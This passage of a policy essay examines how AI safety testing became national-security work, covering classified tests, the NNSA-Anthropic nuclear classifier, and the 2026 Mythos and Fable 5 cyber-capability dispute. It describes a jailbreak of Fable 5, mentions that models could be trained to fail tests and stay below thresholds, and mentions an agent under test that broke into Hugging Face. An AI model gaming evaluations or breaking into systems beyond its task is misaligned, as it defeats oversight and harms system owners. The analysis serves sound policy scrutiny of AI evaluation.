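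The older methods don't cover every danger either. When a hacker downloads a model, no one has defined its use for a safety engineer, and no official has to accept the risk. Capability tests are meant to show what the hacker could do with the model, and MIL-STD-882 was not written for that purpose. An army that buys a model needs evidence from both the older methods and capability tests.

Nor are the older numerical limits always strict enough. Khlaaf and West hold up the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to a risk of death no higher than about 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose AI had a 1% chance each year of killing 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. The average person's yearly risk would be

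$$0.01 \times \frac{10\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = \frac{1}{80{,}000}.$$

That is well within Starr's limit, but few people would find it acceptable. Khlaaf and West note that democracies therefore consider the chance that a single event will kill many people, as well as the risk to each individual. They are right that governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI, and that companies have been choosing their own.

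Khlaaf and West group the UK's AI Security Institute with Task Force Lima, but the institute's research agenda includes some of the methods they recommend. The institute uses fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and it defines a safety case much as engineers do. But it was never meant to declare a system safe or decide whether a company may release it. Someone else has to decide whether the risks it estimates are acceptable.

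The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* makes a different criticism, that the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory was a sign of a turn toward the military use of frontier AI. Kyle said the partnership had a narrower purpose, to assess whether models have scientific abilities that could also be used to cause harm. Such an assessment doesn't commit the ministry to using the models.

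### Budgets, access and political cover

The case for security language is mostly practical. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, priority access to computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their release. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Such connections matter because some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, testers need to know which steps are hardest, and governments restrict much of that information.

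Security officials can also use existing laws, as the Trump administration did when it restricted an Anthropic model under export-control powers. No comparable federal power existed for a model that was merely unsafe.

Most of these advantages did not come from the new names. The UK institute planned tests related to national security from the beginning, and Axios reports that the US center had been testing models since the Biden administration. By mid-2026 the US center had agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. This is good evidence that security work helps governments gain access to AI companies, but much weaker evidence about the value of calling all safety work "security."

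A better argument for the new vocabulary is that it protected the work from a government hostile to regulation. Lutnick associated AI regulation with censorship but still kept the US institute's testing program. The institute would probably have been an easier target if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute, though nobody can test this. The British evidence is weaker because the government there was not trying to get rid of safety research. The UK institute survived the breakup of its parent department in July 2026, when the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved it to the Cabinet Office. By then its official mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI," a phrase that covers both misuse and loss of control.

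Researchers can therefore use security language without giving up the rest of their subject, as long as the remit names those other topics. Britain's research agenda lists autonomous systems as a risk in their own right, so a minister who wanted to end that work would have to remove that item openly, while an American official could let the same work lapse without changing CAISI's remit.

Political cover also has limits. In May 2026 CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). NIST later took down its announcement, according to CIO Dive, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the center was told to do so while the White House prepared its executive order. The June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency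 to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but didn't mention CAISI. In the text annotated by CNAS (2026), those agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

Any civilian institute that justifies its work in security terms risks losing that work to security agencies. If a model's abilities are a national security problem, officials have a good reason to make agencies with more legal power and more experience of secret work responsible for them. Those agencies may act on a finding faster, but they are less likely to publish it.

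## What does classification do to safety findings?

Security agencies can test an AI model against what they know about real attackers and keep dangerous details from those attackers. When they test in secret, outsiders cannot see the test conditions, repeat the test or correct a mistake.

### The barriers

Most AI safety researchers have no security clearance, so they have to guess what attackers want and where attackers get stuck. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) cites a benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge, not weaponization. Judging how much that knowledge would help an attacker requires largely secret information about which groups have tried to make biological weapons and at which step they failed.

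Officials often cannot explain how they used a finding. Suppose an analyst writing a classified assessment of a criminal group cites the invented test in which a model completed 6 of 10 intrusion tasks. The researchers may never hear about it. If they later discover that two of the six successes came from a password left in the test files, they can correct their paper, but they don't know that the analyst needs the correction too. They also can't object if the analyst forgot to mention that the test network had no defenders.

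When an agency runs the test itself, the result may be secret from the start. Anyone who doubts a published score can ask for the questions and run them again, but only a few people are allowed to check a classified score, and they might all work for the agency that produced it. An official who receives the score then has little reason to trust it except the agency's reputation.

The rule for nuclear weapons information is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about nuclear weapons design from the moment the data exist until the government releases them, even if the government had no part in creating them. Lawyers call such data "born secret." In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work.

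*AI "Born Secret"?*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, discusses how the rule could apply to AI. If a developer can stop a model from revealing nuclear secrets, perhaps only the model's outputs would be born secret. If anyone can download the weights, filtering is extremely difficult, so the law might cover the model itself. A company that tests its own model by asking for a weapon design might also create restricted data by accident, and without access to secret information, its staff may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

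### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

Anthropic took this problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they began red-team tests of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. A pilot program that ran until February 2025 also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the results, though it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests.

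Each side had information that it could not hand over:

| | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Classified knowledge of nuclear weapons | The models and users' conversations |
| Shared | A list of warning signs, example prompts and checks on the results | Access to Claude and the results of tests on artificial prompts |
| Kept back | Classified information | Users' data |

The list of warning signs did the most to solve the problem, because it let Anthropic act on NNSA's knowledge without learning the secrets behind it. After a year of testing, NNSA wrote down what separates a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. They used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

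To test the classifier without exposing users' data, Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

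These figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. If a share $h$ of them was harmful, the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of that share that it missed, so

$$1 - 0.052h = 0.962, \qquad h \approx 0.73.$$

About 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas nearly all real conversations about nuclear matters are presumably harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 80 attempts is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even at a rate of 1%, a classifier that screened 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and 10 harmful ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching nine or ten real cases. Anthropic wrote that its result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test was too small to show that.

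In use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-team testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real use. It also did not say whether the final accuracy figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier, and reusing prompts would inflate the figures.

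Publishing even these few numbers was useful because any reader could check news coverage against Anthropic's own account. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the tool had labeled harmful, when they were harmful ones it had missed. Axios corrected the story, but the same mistake in a classified briefing might have lasted much longer.

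Heidy Khlaaf, one of the critics of "safety revisionism", doubts that the classifier matters. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* summarizes her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Phillips's design is a reason to doubt this, because it shows how far someone can get by combining public facts, and a model might do the same. But Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude can. NNSA's red-team results would be the best evidence, but they aren't public.

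Secret work of this kind also depends on good relations between a company and the government. In early 2026, in a dispute over weapons and surveillance, Anthropic refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude, and President Trump ordered agencies to act against the company. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. The dispute put nuclear safety testing in doubt, and no outside group had seen enough of the work to take it over.

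### Secret tests and an unpublished framework

The NNSA project was an early example of a broader policy. In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 applied the approach to hacking. Under that order, agencies use classified benchmarks to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning why.

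There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, as Gladstone AI warned, or to fail it in order to stay below the threshold. If the questions drew on the NSA's hacking methods, publishing them would also teach those methods to attackers.

This argument doesn't apply to the other document the order called for, a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. The order doesn't classify the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it when it was finished in August 2026. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

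On August 4, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the companies agreed to it. Everyone else had to rely on leaks. Unnamed sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition (*Scoop*, 2026). It leaves out open models.

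Secondhand accounts can leave important details unclear. Axios reported that during the government's review "employees would be limited from accessing models," without specifying whose employees. Nolan took it to mean the company's own. That would be an important safeguard, because companies use unreleased models internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were testing one. If the rule applied only to government employees, it would protect the company's property but not limit internal use of its models. Anyone with the text could probably tell quickly which employees the rule covered. People who talk to reporters also choose what to reveal and may have an interest in the outcome.

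AI companies also had little certainty while the White House framework for testing their models was secret. In late August, the television station KEYT described continuing confusion inside the companies about which types of models the government would review. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

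The criticism came from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that oversight belongs where people can see and question it. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models that looked government-approved. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc."

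A commentary in Semafor compares the framework unfavorably with drug approval and car safety, where the tests are public. But it suggests the government had little to hide because it had not yet worked out how to evaluate the models. If so, the secrecy would be less sinister, and the case for publication would be stronger, because outside experts can do more to improve an unfinished method than a finished one.

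When the public can't see test results, it has to rely more on the testers' independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI), were reporting informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the center's independence. The arrangement doesn't prove that anyone changed a result, but outsiders can't check a secret test for political influence by repeating it, as they could with a published one.

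### The fusion center proposal

Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a permanent channel for the government and AI companies to share secrets with each other. Her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would bring together people from different organizations to pool what they know about threats. It would start with biological risks and also cover chemical, nuclear and radiological ones.

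The government would share intelligence about people trying to misuse AI, which would help companies design realistic tests and better classifiers. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, signs of foreign targeting, and findings about their models' abilities. They would not hand over identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Because clearances are slow and generally limited to US citizens, Hersman proposes a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for others who need to know something specific. The center would also prepare less sensitive versions of secret documents for wider sharing, a practice known as using "tear lines."

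The proposal also addresses how export control laws, which are meant to prevent proliferation, can discourage companies from reporting evidence of it. These laws restrict sharing information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that discovers such information in its model's answers could face civil or criminal penalties for sending it to the wrong person, so its lawyers may advise it to keep quiet. Hersman thinks a formal center could establish who may receive such findings and help create legal protection for companies that report them in good faith.

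A permanent center would probably work better than separate deals like the one between Anthropic and NNSA. NNSA tested Anthropic's models for a year before it shared its list of warning signs, and the center might produce a similar list for biology much sooner. It would also help researchers inside the companies better understand the attacker.

The proposal is weakest in how it handles findings that are unwelcome to a company. Hersman wants firewalls to prevent the government from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Without them, companies would hold information back. But if the center learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model, the same firewalls might prevent the center from alerting an agency that could intervene. Companies would also help govern the center, which would run classified tests of their models. Hersman includes protections for civil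 liberties, but no way for people outside the center to check whether its tests are right.

### Getting more of the evidence out

The simplest remedy is an unclassified summary. An agency could usually publish the version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, the number of tasks, and whether people without AI did the same tasks, without revealing any questions or answers. Outsiders could not repeat the test from this summary, but they could see whether an alarming claim rested on one task or a thousand. The score is harder to publish because an attacker might use a high success rate on weapons questions to choose a model. The agency may therefore have a good reason to delay releasing it until the developer has fixed the problem.

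An agency that decides case by case what to publish can release its frightening results and withhold the dull ones. Requiring it to release the same kinds of facts after every test would make this harder. So would lowering the classification of documents after a set period, as Hersman recommends. That period could be short for a result about a model that nobody uses anymore.

Outside reviewers with clearances could check the questions for errors that the public cannot find. A second cleared laboratory could also repeat the test, since classification restricts who may do so but does not forbid it. The public would still have to rely on authority, because it would see the reviewers' verdict without the evidence. Reviewers who disagreed with the agency might be unable to explain why. Still, a result that two separate teams have confirmed deserves more trust than one that only the original team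 has seen.

Company secrecy causes similar problems even when nothing is classified. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, some of which depend on internal tools and proprietary methods.

In late 2026 some companies gave outside evaluators a right to publish. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups publish independently, but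 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed commitments at the White House that included independent audits, though the administration was still relying on the companies to regulate themselves.

A right to publish is valuable because it lets someone who has seen the evidence contradict the company in public, but its value depends on how the company uses redactions. Readers of a redacted document, such as Gladstone AI's 2025 report, cannot tell whether a missing passage would strengthen or undermine the conclusion. Evaluators could solve much of this problem by stating next to each redaction whether the hidden material changes their conclusion.

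These agreements give evaluators access to a company's secrets but not to the government's, so METR's staff could study an Anthropic model closely and still not know how it scored on the NSA's benchmarks. Agencies could offer cleared reviewers similar terms. Reviewers would have a right to publish their conclusions, and agencies could redact only information that the law allows the government to classify.

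## What happened when warnings about one AI model reached Washington in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws in most of the world's important software. In June the US government barred foreigners from the company's newest models, and lifted the ban 18 days later. Much of the evidence behind these decisions was classified or unpublished.

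The case involves three versions of the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April. On June 9 it released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. These two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

### The April warning

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, reports that the AI model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe." It gave the model to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and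 to more than 40 others, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

The warning was incomplete as a threat assessment because it gave no probabilities and no date more exact than "it will not be long." But outsiders could check part of it. Anthropic described some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company hasn't changed its account.

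It is unclear how much more than this officials saw. Forecast International's *Anthropic's “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats their apparent acceptance of the warning as modest evidence that the danger was real. But it notes that they may have had little information beyond the public announcement, and that nobody knew whether Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had consulted the government's own technical experts.

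Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the hardest task the model completed was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

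AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. There were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Most of the discussion was about what criminals or hostile states might do with such a model. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to also ask what the model might do by itself when given a hard goal and some autonomy. They published the paper on April 29, less than three months before OpenAI disclosed that an agent under test had broken into Hugging Face. The measures Washington took in June still mainly addressed misuse.

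### A voluntary order

President Trump signed the executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The law firm A&O Shearman credits Mythos and a rival OpenAI system with reshaping the administration's approach to AI. This inference from the timing is reasonable because much of the order concerns software flaws. For example, the order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

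News reports described the order's voluntary vetting as a review of up to a month before a model's public release. The text published by the White House places this period earlier, before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners." A review tied to public release would never have begun for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partners and never planned to release to the public.

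Anthropic was meanwhile giving more organizations access. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new participants and reported that the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Two days later Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent urging the administration to strengthen the financial sector's defenses as Anthropic prepared to release models as capable as Mythos. The committee released the letter as *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026).

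The order gave agencies 60 days to design the vetting framework. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after seven days, so there was no agreed process for deciding whether the release was safe enough. Before the release, the company had worked with the US government, AISI and others to test Fable 5's safeguards. But according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

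### The June 12 directive

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. These can apply within the country because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export." Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

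According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The official who spoke to Axios said the Commerce Department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. That company was Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, writes that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly discussed the matter with officials as a problem with frontier models in general.

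Amazon's researchers had actually tested Fable 5. The official's reference to Mythos makes the finding sound worse because it suggests someone had unlocked the more dangerous product. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would be just as serious if it gave the public everything Mythos 5 could do, so the seriousness of the finding depended on how much Amazon's method had unlocked.

The ban was also a poor match for the stated danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, but the directive barred only foreigners, including friendly ones. AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview for the British government, lost access, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The mismatch probably arose because export controls, the power the government had available, sort people by nationality and location. The government may also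 have been most worried about foreign states, but it didn't say so publicly at the time.

### Was the model uniquely dangerous?

Anthropic objected that the government had "only given us verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

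Anthropic gave more detail at the end of June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from the company's first statement. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

By that comparison, the jailbreak added very little to what attackers already had. But Anthropic was testing its own product against an unpublished report, and matching one demonstration doesn't rule out worse uses of the method. A determined attacker would have tried it on harder tasks. Anthropic maintained that the method exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. It also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

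The company also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if it became a general standard, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. That is probably right, but the government hadn't announced any standard, so nobody could tell whether it meant to treat other companies the same way.

More than 100 security experts, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks," according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7. They thought it was dangerous to take good tools from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing.

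Their claim about the models is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Even Alex Stamos, who organized the letter, makes an exception in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), where he says that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack.

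Separating the tasks resolves much of the disagreement. Many models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Developing exploits is harder, and the research group Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance in it. Carrying out a whole attack is harder still, and only Mythos Preview managed it in AISI's simulation. The letter's claim is therefore a good argument for restoring Fable 5, if its safeguards blocked the harder tasks. It is a weaker argument for Mythos 5, because the case for access to that model depended more on how carefully Anthropic had vetted the users.

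### How the ban ended

The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's specific method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure doesn't cover variations on the method that an attacker might try.

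In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick bases the decision to lift the restrictions on a new evaluation of "diversion risks." In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who isn't allowed to have it. The term fits a shipment of chips better than a jailbreak, because the user in a jailbreak often has legitimate access and the problem is what they can make the model do.

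According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick says in a letter seen by Reuters that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's list of commitments includes earlier government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work. But early access was supposed to be voluntary under the June 2 order, and Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse because it had just lost its two newest products.

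Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

With such a scale, officials could have asked on June 12 about more than whether a jailbreak existed. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would grade. None of the criteria covers who is likely to attack, so officials would have to add that from intelligence.

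### One sentence and its retellings

The day before the directive, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI, Senator Mark Warner argued for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Warner, who is also vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source.

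The sentence was already secondhand. Rudd had presumably heard about the test from the people who ran it before describing it to Warner. None of the witnesses at the hearing could correct it. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four, from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute.

The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* quoted Warner accurately but left out that the remark was part of an argument for mandatory testing. The article was about the export ban, so readers saw the remark in a story about the government restricting the same technology. Over the weekend of June 20, social media users turned the remark into "NSA confirms a breach."

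News sites changed it too. Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, kept "almost" in the quotation but dropped it from the headline. The article also called the event a breach and attributed the words directly to Rudd. Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, still described the event as a test but identified the model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only two days before Warner spoke. The testers may have had early access to Mythos 5, or they may have used Mythos Preview.

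Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then said on X that it would be "a mistake to read that literally" and that caveats should have accompanied the quotation. Joshi thought the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions. This was a sensible guess by an experienced journalist, but not a report of how the NSA had run the test.

On June 23 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on sensitive government systems. The model had found some vulnerabilities within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

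| Version | What the model did | Which systems | Described as a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, June 11 | "Broke into" them | "Almost all of our classified systems" | Not in the quoted sentence |
| The Economist | "Broke into" them | The same | No |
| Mishra, June 21 | "Broke into" them, a "breach" | All of the NSA's classified systems in the headline, "almost all" in the text | No |
| Chomsky | Penetrated them | Almost all of the NSA's systems | Yes |
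| Official quoted by the Associated Press, June 23 | Found vulnerabilities | "Highly sensitive and secure" government systems | Yes |

Warner referred to "our classified systems," which could mean the whole government's. Mishra's headline and Chomsky's article narrowed this to the NSA's systems. Straight Arrow similarly wrote, while debunking the rumor, that Warner's comments suggested the model had accessed the NSA's classified systems. The official's account doesn't confirm that the model accessed anything.

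The official's account also doesn't show that Warner was wrong. Finding a flaw is different from using it to break in. The testers may have only found flaws, or the model may have exploited them later, with or without human help. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that the correction rests on one anonymous source. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

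The public therefore doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, what access and tools the model started with, whether anyone was defending the systems, or how long the same work would have taken skilled people. These details are especially important because AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview can defeat strong defenses. Classified networks ought to be well defended, so the secret test may be the best evidence available. The agencies have good reasons not to say which systems had flaws, but disclosing whether the model exploited any probably wouldn't help an attacker much.

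A model that finds flaws in secure government systems within hours is reason enough to test such models before release. Warner's stronger wording, "broke into," was unnecessary and made the argument depend on a claim that the public cannot check.

According to Chomsky's headline, the United States limited access to the models "after" the test, which a reader could easily take to mean "because of" it. Both Anthropic and the official who spoke to Axios attributed the directive to the reported jailbreak. Officials who knew about the test may have been quicker to take a jailbreak seriously, but that is speculation.

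### The developer as a security risk

By then, the government was also treating Anthropic itself as a threat. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's October report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was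 unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's concern about capability is real. A developer could change a model in an update or make it refuse certain tasks, and an army that depended on the model might find out at a bad moment. But any company that maintains its own models could do this, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. A threat assessment would also need evidence of intent, and the obvious candidate is the company's request for limits on use. But stating limits openly before signing a contract is quite different from planning secret sabotage. The Pentagon could have dealt with the disagreement by buying from someone else.

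The Washington think tank CEPA makes a related objection, arguing that using the designation against an American company for declining a commercial arrangement could weaken a tool that has genuine security purposes. It also points to the NSA's use of Mythos. The two policies can be consistent, since an agency might run supervised tests with a model it would not rely on in combat, but they were awkward to combine in practice. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported in late June that some government security staff could no longer use the model.

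The designation could also affect which safety findings reach the government. A developer might find that its model is too unreliable for some military task and want to put that limit in a contract. After the September ruling, its lawyers would have to consider whether the Pentagon might treat the request as evidence that the company is a threat.

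## How does China enter the argument?

The export-control ban on Anthropic's models applied to all foreigners, but the country that American officials name most often in debates about AI is China. China framing means presenting an AI finding mainly through what it means for competition with China. It usually relies on one or more of four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What people often offer instead |
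|---|---|---|
| China will steal US models | Records tying a break-in, an insider or a set of accounts to a Chinese actor, and signs of what the actor got | The high quality of a new Chinese model |
| China will misuse AI | A Chinese actor, an operation, and an estimate of what AI added to it | An attack in which someone used a Chinese model |
| Chinese models are unsafe | Tests of Chinese and other models under the same conditions | The developer's nationality |
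| China will get ahead | Repeated measurements of both countries' best models, including unreleased ones | One ranking or benchmark |

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China made all four claims in a joint report on Chinese models in American business. One of the report's examples shows how easily the claims can be confused. In the autumn of 2026 someone breached several South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breach is evidence that a Chinese model can help an attacker, but it is evidence that China misuses AI only if the attacker worked for China, which we can't determine from the tool's origin.

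The claims are also in tension. A company that depends on copying American models needs those models to keep improving, so heavy copying is a reason to doubt that China will soon be ahead. The claims also call for different responses: better laboratory security against theft, stronger defenses against misuse, and warnings to customers about unsafe products.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

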